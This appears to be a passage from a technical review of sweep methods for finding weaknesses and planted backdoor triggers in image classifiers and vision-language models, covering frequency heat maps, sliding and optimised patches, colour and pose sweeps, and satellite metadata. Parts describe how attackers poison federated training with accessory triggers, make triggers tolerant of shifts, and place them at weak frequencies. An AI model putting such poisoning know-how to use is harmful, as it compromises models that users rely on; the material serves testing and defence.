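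where X is the original image, U is a wave with ℓ2 norm 1, v sets the norm of the added wave, and r is +1 or −1 at random. They treated each colour channel independently, so the stripes can be coloured. Because of the random sign, each error rate is an average over opposite versions of the stripes, and at least one fixed version must do as well as the average. Their maps have the lowest frequencies at the centre, whereas the maps of Tsuzuku and Sato have the highest there.

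The CIFAR-10 test used a Wide ResNet, 1,000 images and waves with norm v = 4. The ImageNet test used a ResNet-50, the full validation set and v = 15.7. Both normally trained networks were highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The ResNet-50 classified 76% of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly. Some waves with norm 15.7 reduced its accuracy to below 30%, and some with norm 24 reduced it to below 10%, although a person could still recognise the pictures. An attacker could use the same map to put a planted trigger at a frequency where the network is already weak.

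They then tested whether two training methods could remove the weakness. Gaussian noise augmentation adds random pixel noise to the training images, and adversarial training uses images altered to fool the network. On CIFAR-10, both methods made the network much more robust to high frequencies but less robust to the very lowest. When they added noise containing only the lowest frequencies, the normally trained network had less than half the error rate of the other two.

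The same trade-off appeared with everyday image damage. Noise training raised accuracy from 68% to 92% on CIFAR-10 images with shot noise, the grain seen in dim photographs. But it lowered accuracy from 90% to 72% on foggy images and from 82% to 57% on images with altered contrast. Fog and contrast changes are mostly low-frequency, while noise is spread evenly over all frequencies and so has far more high-frequency content than a photograph. Yin and colleagues argue that noise training teaches a network to ignore high frequencies and rely more on low ones, so damage to the low frequencies does more harm.

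This explanation is incomplete, because training on low-frequency noise did not help with fog. They measured how strongly fog changes each frequency on average, then trained a network on random noise with the same strengths. The network's heat map improved at low frequencies, as expected, but its accuracy on fog fell at every severity, from 96% to 91% at the mildest and from 74% to 46% at the highest.

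A good result on single waves is not enough to predict how a network will handle a natural disturbance made of the same frequencies, such as fog. One suggested reason is that networks cannot learn to ignore low frequencies as easily as high ones, because photographs carry so much of their content there. Another possible reason is that the noise matched only the average strength of each wave, while real fog combines waves into a smooth haze and also reduces the contrast of what lies behind it.

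Training on a wider variety of changes worked better. AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations such as rotations and colour changes, raised average accuracy over all kinds of damage from 77% to 86%, and accuracy on fog from 90% to 95%. Yin and colleagues had removed its brightness and contrast steps because the benchmark tests those directly. This network still did worse than the normally trained one at some frequencies in the heat map.

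### Which frequencies are worst

Tsuzuku and Sato found ImageNet networks sensitive to low and middle frequencies and fairly robust to high ones, while Yin and colleagues found high sensitivity everywhere except at the lowest frequencies. These findings seem to conflict, but the two papers used waves of very different sizes and reported the sizes in different units. In an image of N × N pixels, a wave with norm v changes a pixel by at most v√2/N. For v = 15.7 and N = 224, that is 0.099 of the full brightness range, or about 25 out of 255.

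| Images | Paper | ℓ2 norm per channel | Largest pixel change (out of 255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Tsuzuku and Sato | 6.2 | 10 |
| ImageNet | Tsuzuku and Sato | 12.4 | 20 |
| ImageNet | Yin and colleagues | 15.7 | 25 |
| ImageNet | Yin and colleagues | 24 | 39 |
| ImageNet | Yin and colleagues | 40 | 64 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tsuzuku and Sato | 0.9 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Yin and colleagues | 4 | 45 |

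The conversion assumes that Yin and colleagues applied the norm to each colour channel separately, which is how their description reads. If the norm covers all three channels together, their ImageNet values become about 15, 22 and 37, and the CIFAR-10 value becomes 26. Their CIFAR-10 waves were stronger under either reading. When the stripes are strong enough, nearly every frequency causes errors, so a heat map shows how far the weak region extends but not which frequencies cause the most errors.

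The main ImageNet heat map also covers only the central 63 × 63 cells of a 224 × 224 grid, or about 8% of all frequencies. These go up to 31 repeats across the image, out of a possible 112, so "all but the lowest" on this map means roughly the frequencies that Tsuzuku and Sato call low to middle. Yin and colleagues' map of the full spectrum, at norm 40, shows error of at least 95% in a large area around the centre. The two sets of results are therefore compatible on ImageNet, and the weakest region is probably at frequencies well below those of the finest stripes.

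### Gradients and missing frequencies

A full sweep of a large image takes thousands of runs. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) describe a faster method for testers who have the weights. They compute the gradient of the loss, which measures how fast the loss changes as each pixel changes, and they proved that the Fourier transform of this gradient gives the rate of change for every wave. One forward and one backward pass through the network therefore cover the whole spectrum for that image. They then add up the squared rates in rings of similar frequency and express each ring's sum as a share of the total.

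Gradients averaged over 1,000 images showed that most ImageNet networks were most sensitive to middle frequencies, which matches Tsuzuku and Sato's sweep. CIFAR-10 networks were most sensitive to high frequencies, and SVHN networks to low ones. These gradients predicted the results of a sweep fairly well: when Krishnamachari and colleagues added waves to the test images, CIFAR-10 errors peaked at middle to high frequencies and SVHN errors at low to middle ones. Because the same kind of network peaks at different frequencies on different datasets, convolution cannot be the only cause, and the training data must help determine which frequencies a network responds to.

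The gradient describes only very small changes, so it may miss an effect that starts at a certain strength. It also does not test whether one wave works on many images. Two photographs can be sensitive to the same frequency but with the crests in different places. The squared gradient at that frequency is then large for both, but no single wave is the best attack on both. A tester can use the gradient to choose promising frequencies but still has to add the waves to the images to count the failures.

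Krishnamachari and colleagues also used the measure in training, by penalising sensitivity to chosen frequencies. A CIFAR-10 network penalised for relying on middle and high frequencies scored 78.3% on images stripped of nearly all fine detail, compared with 18.6% for a standard network. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 94.9% to 87.1%. As with noise training, the weakness moved to other frequencies, and the network became most sensitive to low-frequency waves.

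Another approach is to remove frequencies and measure the drop in accuracy. In *Dissecting the High-Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Abello, Hirata and Wang (2021) split the spectrum into rings that each held the same share of the images' energy, then removed one ring at a time. The results differed radically between datasets. Changing the network's design altered the size of the drops but hardly affected their pattern. Middle to high frequencies always mattered most relative to how much their removal altered the image. Abello and colleagues conclude that "mid-frequency" bias would be a better name than the usual "high-frequency" bias.

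Removing a wave from an image tests whether the network uses it, and adding one tests whether it disturbs the network. The two tests can give different results because a network may respond strongly to a wave that rarely occurs in photographs. Removing rings one at a time can also miss frequencies that matter only in combination.

Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2024), in *Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness of Image Models using Axiomatic Spectral Importance Decomposition*, test every combination of frequency bands. They credit each band with its average contribution over all the combinations it could join, a method from game theory. M bands have 2^M combinations, so eight bands need 256 filtered versions of each image. This is feasible only because the bands are broad enough to keep M small.

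*A Fourier Perspective of Feature Extraction and Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes attacks on ImageNet networks that were confined to chosen frequency bands. Low-frequency features resisted the attacks better, while attacks at any frequency disturbed the high-frequency features. When the two kinds of feature indicated different labels, the high-frequency ones often determined the prediction. This may help explain why faint stripes can change a network's prediction even when a person can still see the shape clearly.

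### Frequency shortcuts

Networks can learn to use frequencies that people barely notice. Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on ImageNet pictures reduced to faint high-frequency traces, and accuracy still reached 50%. A frequency shortcut is a small set of frequencies that a network relies on heavily to recognise one class, usually because they correspond to a simple texture.

In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023), Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues looked for shortcuts by removing frequencies one at a time and keeping those that mattered most for a class. They found that networks learn "zebra" and "humming bird" earlier than other classes, because both have distinctive frequencies that are easy to pick up.

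Their method would have taken an estimated 8,500 hours on the full ImageNet. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, reduced this to 220 hours with a coarse-to-fine search. They divide the spectrum into large blocks, keep a random 60% of them, delete the rest, and measure how well the network still recognises each class. They repeat this with many random selections, then take the best ones for each class into the next stage, which uses smaller blocks. After six stages, about 5% of the spectrum remains. If the network still recognises most images of a class from those frequencies alone, they count the class as having a shortcut.

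Because this search tests frequencies in groups, it finds shortcuts that the older method missed. In a test with ten ImageNet classes, it found strong shortcuts for six, while the older method found them for two. The airliner shortcut depended on a group of frequencies, none of which was decisive alone. The frequencies from the new search were enough to recognise 88% of the airliner images, compared with 8% for those from the older method.

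The strongest case on the full ImageNet was the class "window screen" (insect mesh). A ResNet-18 recognised 66% of the original window-screen photographs and 94% of the same photographs after the filter had removed about 95% of their frequencies. A larger ResNet and a vision transformer behaved similarly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the networks rely mostly on the shortcut for such classes and learn little else about them.

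A high score on filtered window screens might instead occur because the filter leaves a mesh-like residue on every picture, causing the network to classify them all as window screens. The share of real window screens that the network recognises cannot distinguish these explanations, so a tester would also need to filter pictures of other classes. If the network labelled most of those "window screen" too, the filter would itself be a trigger with a target label.

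The networks did better on classes with shortcuts than on classes without them when the images had added noise, blur or weather effects, which largely preserve texture. They did worse on the classes with shortcuts when the images were cartoons, paintings or toys, which mostly lose the texture. A benchmark that preserves texture can therefore make a network that depends on shortcuts look robust.

### Vision transformers and vision-language models

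Most of these results come from convolutional networks designed before 2020. Many newer systems use vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and relate them through attention, which computes how much weight each patch should give to the others. The theorem about stacked convolutions does not apply to attention.

Krishnamachari and colleagues measured gradients in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet and found it sensitive to high as well as middle frequencies. *Beyond Compression* (2026), however, cites earlier work in which attention weakened high frequencies more with each layer, which suggests that fine stripes should have little effect. Both findings may hold, since a label can still depend on a signal that the layers have weakened.

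*Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human visual system?* (Cai, Yin and colleagues, 2025) applies a test from the study of human eyesight to large general-purpose vision models. The test measures how faint a pattern can be at each frequency before a viewer stops noticing it. Two of the models, OpenCLIP and SAM-2, responded very inconsistently from one frequency to the next. Many models were less sensitive at low frequencies, perhaps because they had learned during training to ignore gradual changes in lighting.

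*Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to eight open vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. The researchers showed each model noise patches, each limited to one frequency band, at many contrast levels and asked whether the image contained a pattern. A model's threshold for a band was the contrast at which it answered "yes" half the time.

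Hernández-Cámara and colleagues then added noise from each frequency band to photographs of ten kinds of object, keeping the total distortion the same. Two InternVL3 models, with 2 and 8 billion parameters, lost the most accuracy when the noise was at the frequencies they detected best. If this holds for other models, a tester could find the weak bands with yes-or-no questions and no labelled photographs. But the researchers show the relation for only these two models, and the measured thresholds shifted when they reworded the question.

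This experiment used fresh random noise each time, so it locates the frequency bands where the model is weak but does not show that one fixed pattern fools the model on most images. Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) do not show this either in *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations*. They altered chosen frequencies of an image step by step, keeping whichever change moved the model's answer furthest in the direction they wanted. In five models from the Qwen and BLIP families, barely visible changes to middle frequencies made captions shorter and vaguer, and changes to high frequencies made models judge generated pictures to be real. They searched separately for each image, so the changes they found are adversarial examples rather than triggers.

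With a vision-language model, the result of a sweep can depend on the question as well as the image. *HAFI-VLM* (2026) reports that the image encoder has nearly the same frequency profile on every benchmark, and that full retraining on a text-reading task did not remove this rigidity. In a standard model, the encoder receives no information about the question, so it processes the image the same way whatever the question is. A stripe pattern that disrupts the encoder might therefore cause errors on many questions.

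The language part of the model can still use the encoder's output differently for each question. Bucarelli, Wani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter*, measured this in models from the Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision families by recording the attention from a question's words to each image patch. They applied the Fourier transform to this attention map to find whether attention varied broadly or in fine detail across the image. Answers shifted most when the damage to the image fell in the same frequency bands as the question's attention. Questions about small details, such as the colour of a cup left of a chair, concentrated the attention in fewer bands and made answers less stable.

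Adding polite filler such as "Please read the following question carefully" had the opposite effect, spreading the attention over more bands. In the 8-billion-parameter models, it cut by 70–81% the variance in how much image damage changed the correct answer's score. Part of that reduction is an effect of the scoring scale, because the filler also raised the score on undamaged images to near its maximum. But it also widened the gap between the correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one, so the models did become more decisive.

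High-frequency damage moved the answers least in three of the four experiments that Bucarelli and colleagues ran. But ordinary damage such as blur, compression and brightness changes differs in overall strength as well as in frequency, so this result does not show that such models tolerate fine stripes. The attention map is also coarse, since a grid of 12 × 16 patches can represent at most 8 cycles across the picture, while the finest stripes in the image repeat hundreds of times. A sweep comparable to the ones on older networks would add one fixed wave of equal strength at each frequency. It would also repeat the test with several kinds of question, because a frequency that looks harmless for "Is there a cat?" may matter when the question is about a small detail.

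## Sweeps over patches, colours and viewing conditions

A tester can also vary most other properties of an image in steps, such as brightness, hue or the angle of the object, and plot accuracy against the level of one property. This plot is called an item-response curve. The method comes from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures how people's responses change as a stimulus gets stronger or weaker. An optician uses it when showing a patient smaller and smaller letters.

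### Item-response curves

RichardWebster, Anthony and Scheirer (2016) drew such curves in *PsyPhy* for five ImageNet networks, including AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16. For each of the 1,000 classes, they picked the training image that the network classified correctly with the highest score. They altered that image in 200 steps of increasing size and recorded the share of classes that the network still got right at each step. The alterations included blur, brightness, contrast, sharpness and partial covering. Each type of alteration took 201,000 runs per network.

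Each network started from the images it classified most confidently, so any fall in accuracy must come from the alteration. The curves therefore show best cases, since a network would probably fail sooner on photographs it classifies with less confidence.

Raising the contrast quickly reduced every network's accuracy, while lowering the contrast had little effect until the objects were very faint. An average over both directions would hide this difference. In another test, the networks had to decide which of two pictures matched a sample, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. When the object shrank to 20% of its original size, accuracy fell to about 60% or lower, although the object's structure was still clearly visible.

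The shape of an accuracy curve helps separate triggers from general loss of image quality. A steady decline suggests that the image is getting harder to read, while a sudden drop at one level, with good accuracy on both sides, suggests a trigger. RichardWebster and colleagues smoothed their curves with a moving average over 15 levels, which suits steady declines but can hide a narrow failure. A drop from 90% to 0% at a single level would appear as a dip to 84%. Each point also averages over all classes, so a failure in one class out of 1,000 moves the curve by only 0.1 percentage points. A tester looking for triggers should therefore keep the raw points and plot each class separately.

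Psychophysical experiments can also test whether a person would still label an altered image correctly. Most trigger studies instead limit the size of the change. RichardWebster and colleagues showed 24 people altered images for 50 milliseconds each. People and networks performed similarly in only two of eleven experiments. People usually did better, but they did worse on very low contrast and on raised brightness. The comparison is rough, because each person saw only five images per alteration and chose among at most three labels, while the networks sometimes chose among 1,000.

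*Psychophysical Evaluation of Deep Re-Identification Models* (Nicholson, 2020) applied the method to networks that recognise the same pedestrian in different camera views. Most of the networks did well on the standard datasets but not on images with simulated weather, occlusion or misalignment.

### Sliding a patch across an image

A tester can find which parts of an image affect a model's output by sliding a small patch across the image and recording how the output changes at each position. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) describes the basic version, in which the patch is grey and the result is a heat map of changes in the probability of one label. A 35 × 35 pixel patch has 190 × 190 = 36,100 possible positions on a 224 × 224 pixel image. Moving it five pixels at a time reduces this to 1,444.

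*Grad-CAM* (2016) mapped how covering different regions of an image changed the score for "tiger cat". Covering some regions lowered the score, so those regions held evidence for the cat. Covering others raised it, possibly because they held evidence for a competing class.

The size of the patch makes a large difference. *Exploring the interpretability of deep neural networks used for gravitational lens finding* (2021) studied networks that look for galaxies whose gravity bends the light of objects behind them. Covering one pixel had a negligible effect on the classification, so the researchers covered areas five pixels wide. They used rings because the bent light appears at a certain distance from the galaxy's centre. *Grad-CAM* tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and settled on 35 as a compromise between sharp and smooth maps. A review of medical image analysis, *Explainable Artificial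 Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), warns that large masks can remove several features at once, while small ones give noisy results.

The same review warns that solid-colour patches create unrealistic tissue, which can make the maps misleading. This is a flaw when the goal is to learn which part of the tissue the model uses, but in a search for triggers it may be the finding, because the grey square itself could be causing the error. To check, a tester can repeat the sweep with a realistic fill, as *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* does with a program that paints in plausible content. If grey changes the answer and the realistic fill does not, the patch is responsible rather than the loss of the tissue it covered.

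To get evidence of a trigger, the tester has to put the same patch at each position on many images and record the fool ratio for that position, because a heat map for one image is not enough. A single map is more useful when an image already looks suspicious. For example, if covering the Post-it note on a stop sign restores the right answer, the sweep has located the trigger.

### Patches that an optimiser designs

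A sliding grey square tests many positions but only one pattern. An adversarial patch is a patch whose pixels an optimiser has chosen so that it produces a target label on many images. The optimiser looks for the pattern δ that minimises

the average of L(f(paste(x, δ, t)), y_t) over images x and placements t

where paste puts the patch on the image, and t describes its position, size and lighting. It starts from random pixels, pastes them onto a batch of images, and computes how the loss would change if each patch pixel became slightly brighter or darker. It then adjusts the pixels and repeats the process on another batch. Averaging over many placements produces a patch that tolerates being moved. Fixing the placement makes the problem easier, but the patch may then work only there.

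The method needs a gradient through every step from the patch to the loss, which is hard to get when the images are more than simple composites. For patches on traffic signs, Reese and colleagues had to work around parts of their image generator, including the rain and fog effects, because no gradient passed through them. They optimised patches at three sizes on the sign and three in the background, starting from five random patterns for each. This is a coarse sweep over size and position, with an optimiser choosing the pattern. Plain black or noisy squares in the background had no effect even at the largest size, while optimised patches of the same size often worked.

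### Moving and recolouring a planted trigger

When the trigger is already known, a sweep around it can measure how closely an input must match it to cause the failure. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) used a 3 × 3 black and grey square in the bottom right corner of 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 images as the trigger. Moving the square by two or three pixels at test time reduced the attack success rate from 100% to below 50%.

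They also kept the square in place and varied the value of its grey pixels from 0 to 255; the value in training was 128. Darker values reduced the ASR sharply, but brighter ones, which increased the contrast, had no effect, so the network did not need the exact shade.

These tolerances determine how fine a sweep has to be. If a 3 × 3 trigger still works one pixel away from its original position, a tester can move the patch three pixels at a time, which reduces the 900 positions on a 32 × 32 image to 100. The brightness results also suggest trying high-contrast patches first. But both results come from one small trigger on small images, and other triggers may have different tolerances.

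An unknown trigger of this type is easy to disrupt. Flipping every image left to right before classification moved the square to the opposite corner, and its ASR on a VGG-19 network fell from 100% to 1.1%. Accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 91.9% to 91.0%. Another planted trigger kept an ASR of about 96% after flipping, as expected for a trigger that looks the same in a mirror. Shrinking the image slightly and padding it back to full size reduced that trigger's ASR to 3.7%, but also lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about four percentage points.

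An attacker can reduce this weakness by randomly transforming the poisoned images during training. Li and colleagues did this, and the resulting triggers were much more tolerant of such changes. They connect this with attacks in the physical world, where distance and camera angle vary. A trigger that works on a real road may therefore be easier to find with a coarse sweep than one that works only at an exact spot in a digital image.

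### Hue, saturation and colour balance

For colour sweeps, testers usually describe each pixel by its hue, saturation and brightness instead of its red, green and blue values. Hue is an angle on a colour wheel, with red at 0°, green at 120° and blue at 240°. Saturation runs from grey to fully coloured. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) defines a hue shift as adding the same angle to the hue of every pixel, so a shift of 120° turns red into green and green into blue. A change in colour balance, such as the yellow cast of indoor lighting, takes two numbers to describe, the strength of red and the strength of blue relative to green. A sweep with 20 levels of each needs 400 settings.

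Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, rotated the hue of ImageNet photographs in steps of 36°. A normally trained ResNet-34 classified 73.9% of the unaltered photographs correctly. Its accuracy averaged 61.8% over all ten angles, including 0°, so it averaged about 60.5% over the nine rotations. Accuracy was particularly low at some angles.

The network scored 62.4% on greyscale versions of the photographs, which are roughly the end point of a saturation sweep. Wrong colours were therefore slightly worse on average than no colour. Neither change is a trigger by the usual definition, because the network still got right most of the photographs it had got right before.

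Kihara and colleagues compared this network with others that had learned to rely less on colour. One kind learned both from the true labels and by imitating a "teacher" network trained on recordings from an event camera, which registers changes in brightness but not colour. Another kind imitated a teacher trained on black and white outlines.

| Training | Unaltered photographs | Average over ten hues | Greyscale |
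|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 73.9% | 61.8% | 62.4% |
| Labels and event-camera teacher | 69.7% | 65.4% | 64.6% |
| Event-camera teacher only | 53.5% | 52.4% | 52.6% |
| Labels and outline teacher | 71.2% | 66.1% | 65.1% |

The network that learned only from the event-camera teacher barely reacted to hue, but it was much less accurate overall, so a flat item-response curve does not by itself show that a model is good. Adversarial training made networks more robust to high-frequency noise but did not help with colour. The adversarially trained network averaged 50.6% over the ten hues and 49.5% in greyscale, although part of the gap may reflect generally lower accuracy.

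*Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2023) changes the network's design so that its filters respond to several hue-rotated versions of the same pattern, which improved accuracy under hue shifts on every dataset tested. *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes earlier work in which recolouring photographs or turning them into negatives sharply reduced networks' accuracy, though recolouring barely affected people's. Training networks on the altered images improved their accuracy on such images but somewhat reduced it on ordinary ones.

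Colour sometimes helps determine the correct label, so a changed prediction in a colour sweep is not necessarily an error. For example, a lemon whose hue is shifted towards red can reasonably pass for an orange.

### The colour of a planted trigger

Colour also affects how well an attacker can plant a trigger. *Color Matters* (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, 2026) tested this in federated learning, where several participants train a shared model on their own data and send only their weight changes to a server. Ten participants trained a network to classify hair as black, blond, brown or grey in celebrity photographs. Two of them were attackers, who used an image editor to add face masks or sunglasses to some pictures and labelled those pictures with the wrong hair colour.

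The researchers tested each accessory in black and in white, keeping everything else the same. They also repeated the experiment with a stronger attack and a server that filtered out unusual weight changes. The table shows the mean attack success rate (ASR) and its standard deviation, both in percent.

| Trigger | Target hair | Black | White | Black, with defence | White, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
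| Mask | Blond | 84.7 ± 11.1 | 91.7 ± 2.1 | 71.8 ± 35.5 | 86.1 ± 11.1 |
| Mask | Black | 99.9 ± 0.3 | 91.3 ± 4.2 | 99.8 ± 0.4 | 95.5 ± 0.8 |
| Sunglasses | Blond | 87.9 ± 4.4 | 94.1 ± 2.3 | 90.1 ± 2.6 | 96.9 ± 2.2 |
| Sunglasses | Black | 96.6 ± 1.4 | 93.0 ± 1.1 | 97.7 ± 1.2 | 94.9 ± 1.2 |

White worked better when the target was blond hair, and black worked better when the target was black hair. Some of the differences are uncertain, especially for masks with blond as the target, where the results for black masks varied widely. But the colour closer to the target worked better in all eight comparisons. If colour made no difference and the comparisons were independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 256. The comparisons share the same photographs and two target classes, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure suggests.

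Herath and colleagues trained a separate model for each colour, so their results show how easily a model learns each trigger. They don't show how far a trigger can change after training, which Li and colleagues tested by recolouring the trigger of a single trained network. A white mask might also make a clean model slightly more likely to answer "blond". Testing the same pictures on a clean model would show how much of the difference exists without the attack.

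A defence tested against only one colour of a trigger may look stronger than it is. The experiment covers two colours, two accessories and one task, so it cannot show how ASR changes across the full range of hues.

### Familiar objects in strange poses

An object's position and angle are harder to sweep than its colour because they involve six variables, three for rotation and three for movement. With 10° steps for each rotation and ten steps for each direction of movement, a full sweep would cover about 47 million combinations. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li et al., 2018) therefore sampled poses at random.

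The researchers used detailed 3D models of 30 objects from traffic scenes, such as a school bus, a fire truck and a traffic light. A graphics program drew each object against a plain background, and the Inception-v3 network classified the picture. To check how realistic the drawings were, the researchers first tested ordinary upright views from three distances. The network got 83.2% of these right, compared with 77.5% on ImageNet photographs, so the drawings alone did not cause many errors.

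With random poses, the network classified the median object correctly only 3.09% of the time. Changing the lighting from bright to medium or dark made little difference. This figure covers all possible poses, so it doesn't estimate accuracy on pictures from a car's camera, which would rarely show a bus upside down. The sample also included objects very far from the camera, which a person might struggle to recognise too. The network's correct answers came mostly from objects close to the camera.

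A second experiment is more informative about everyday use. Alcorn and colleagues started from poses that the network classified correctly and changed one property at a time, trying 100 random values for each. They recorded how often the network failed and the smallest change that caused a failure.

| Property | Failure rate | Smallest change that caused a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 42% | 2 pixels |
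| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Distance from camera | 81% | 5.4% in apparent size |
| Yaw (turning left or right) | 69% | 10.3° |
| Pitch (tipping forwards or back) | 83% | 8.0° |
| Roll (tipping sideways) | 81% | 9.2° |

These figures are medians over the objects. Small movements were enough to cause errors, but many of the starting poses were already unusual. An object in a common pose, such as a bus seen from the front, may well have to move further before it is misclassified.

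Like triggers, some poses affected many objects. In one slice of the pose space, where only pitch and roll varied, 83% of the sampled poses fooled the network on all 15 four-wheeled vehicles. But the wrong answers varied widely, and the network produced 990 of the 1,000 ImageNet labels across the 30 objects. A random pose therefore has a high fool ratio but usually a low ASR for any one label.

To produce a particular wrong label, the researchers used an optimiser that estimated a gradient by nudging each pose parameter up and down. When the targets were the labels that had already appeared most often, it succeeded in 92% of attempts, compared with 78% for a random search.

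Alcorn and colleagues also tested whether other networks fail on the same poses. Of the poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with high confidence, AlexNet misclassified 99.9% and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4%. AlexNet also misclassified 99.7% of random poses of the same objects, so its transfer rate adds almost no evidence of a shared weakness. YOLOv3, an object detector trained on different photographs, had a failure rate of 75.5%, which is hard to interpret without a similar baseline.

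Retraining on the failures helped mainly with objects the network had seen. Training AlexNet on random poses of the 30 objects cut its error on them from 99.7% to 6.7%, but its error on seven other objects from the same classes fell only from 99.8% to 89.2%. The network seems to have learned what those particular 3D models look like from every side, rather than how to recognise a class of object, such as buses, at any angle.

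### Rendered and generated test sets

Image generators can now sweep conditions that are hard to simulate with a simple filter, such as snow. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) trained small add-ons for an image generator that work like sliders. Moving the snow slider adds more snow to a scene while mostly keeping the object and its shape. They made sliders for six kinds of weather and eight visual styles, and tested more than 40 classifiers on about 192,000 images.

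For each image, Dünkel and colleagues recorded the failure point, the lowest slider setting at which the classifier gives a wrong answer. A histogram of failure points shows whether a model fails gradually or all at once. Failures under snow built up gradually, while most failures in the cartoon style occurred around a setting of 1.5. They suggest that classifiers may start to answer "comic book", an ImageNet label, at that setting. If so, the style acts like a trigger with a target label, although "comic book" is arguably a fair description of a cartoon.

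The ranking of models also changed with the strength of the alteration. On images altered to look like paintings, a standard vision transformer did better than the other designs at low strengths and worse at high ones. A benchmark that tested each alteration at only one strength would not have shown this.

A strong slider setting can destroy the object in a generated image, in which case the classifier is right to give another answer. Dünkel and colleagues built an automatic filter for such images, and a later human check found that about 1% remained. The generator may also change other things along with the snow, because the snow pictures it was trained on shared other features. A failure at a high snow setting therefore cannot always be attributed to the snow.

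In a 3D simulator, a tester can change only the camera angle. *G³VLA* (2026) tested a robot-control model on simulated tasks seen from 16 camera positions used in training and 8 new ones. The robot succeeded in 86.1% of tasks from the familiar positions and 80.6% from the new ones. Adding information about 3D geometry during training raised these figures to 89.1% and 87.0%. These figures are averages over camera positions, so the robot could still have failed every task from one position.

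Averages can hide poor performance under particular conditions. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) compared several general-purpose vision models on pairs of views, grouped by how far apart the views were. DINOv3 was generally the best, but for coat racks and guitar stands it became one of the worst at the most extreme angles.

*Fake or Real, Can Robots Tell?* (2025) asked vision-language models to describe real objects and 3D-printed copies, both seen from above. The best model's score for agreement with reference descriptions fell from 1.43 on the real objects to 0.60 on the copies. The copies differed in both texture and material, so the test shows that appearance matters but not which difference lowered the score. This comparison was not a sweep, which would have varied one of those properties in steps.

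### Searching satellite metadata

When testers can't retake photographs under other conditions, they can sort the ones they have by metadata, the information stored with each image. Reese and colleagues tried this with satellite images. Using a dataset of more than a million images in about 60 classes, they trained a vision transformer to classify sites by type, such as airport or hospital, and it reached 67% accuracy. They then checked whether its errors depended on the hour, the month, the cloud cover or the UTM zone, one of 60 north–south strips used to map the world.

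For each property, they divided the images of one class into two groups. For the hour, one group held the images taken within a window, such as 8:00 to 9:00, and the other held the rest. They compared the error rates of the groups with a z-score:

z = (p − p′) / √(q(1 − q)(1/n + 1/n′))

Here p is the error rate and n is the number of images inside the window, p′ and n′ are the same quantities outside it, and q is the error rate of both groups combined. The numerator is the difference in error rates. The denominator is the typical size of the difference that chance would produce if the window had no effect.

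Suppose the classifier gets 80 of 400 images wrong inside a window and 640 of 1,600 wrong outside it. The error rates are 20% and 40%, and the combined rate is 720/2,000 = 36%. The denominator is √(0.36 × 0.64 × (1/400 + 1/1,600)), or about 0.027, so z is −0.20/0.027, or about −7.5. With a tenth as many images and the same error rates, z would be only −2.4. A large z-score is therefore strong evidence that the error rates differ, but with enough images even a small difference can produce one.

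For military facilities, the most extreme score for time of day was −14.3, for 8:00 to 9:00. The most extreme score for location was −15.5, for UTM zones 36 to 40 (30° to 60° east). Reese and colleagues interpret the location score as fewer errors inside the window than outside, and the negative sign must mean the same for the hour. The classifier therefore did unusually well from 8:00 to 9:00, and an adversary would want the satellite to pass at some other time, although Reese and colleagues describe this hour as a significant natural vulnerability.

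Both scores are also the largest from many tests. For the hour, Reese and colleagues tried 288 windows, starting at each of 24 hours and lasting from 1 to 12 hours. They also tried 72 windows for the month, up to 1,560 for the zone and 21 thresholds for cloud cover, for a total of about 1,940 tests per class. In a single test, a z-score beyond ±1.96 occurs by chance 5% of the time. In 1,940 tests, about 97 scores would be expected to fall outside that range even if none of the properties mattered, and the largest would be well outside it.

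Dividing the 5% by the number of tests raises the threshold to about ±4.2 for one class and ±5.1 for all 60 classes together. This is stricter than necessary, because many of the windows overlap and give similar results. A more exact method is to shuffle the metadata among the images of a class many times, repeating the whole search and recording the largest z-score each time. The real score is significant if it exceeds 95% of the recorded scores.

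Scores of −14.3 and −15.5 pass either threshold easily, so the number of windows does not explain them. A more serious concern is that the formula treats every image as independent. Satellites often photograph the same site repeatedly, and a classifier that recognises a base once will probably recognise it again. If each site appeared in 20 nearly identical images, the effective number of images would be 20 times smaller, and a score of −14.3 would shrink to about −3.2 and no longer pass. Shuffling whole sites instead of single images would correct for this.

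Even a real difference in error rates may not be caused by the hour. Reese and colleagues interpret differences between groups as causal effects by assuming that the metadata properties are independent of each other and of the class. That assumption is doubtful for satellite images, because many imaging satellites pass over each place at about 10:30 a.m. local time. If the dataset records the hour in universal time, a window from 8:00 to 9:00 mostly selects places between about 22° and 38° east, which overlap with zones 36 to 40. The two strongest results for military facilities might then be partly the same result, and the cause might be the kind of base or landscape in that region.

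The classifier receives only the pixels, so changing the time stored with a file would not change its answer. To find a trigger, a tester would need to identify something visible that varies with the hour, such as shadow length. The tester would then alter only the shadows in many images of military facilities and count how often the predicted label changes.

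## Searching for unknown triggers in models where some were planted

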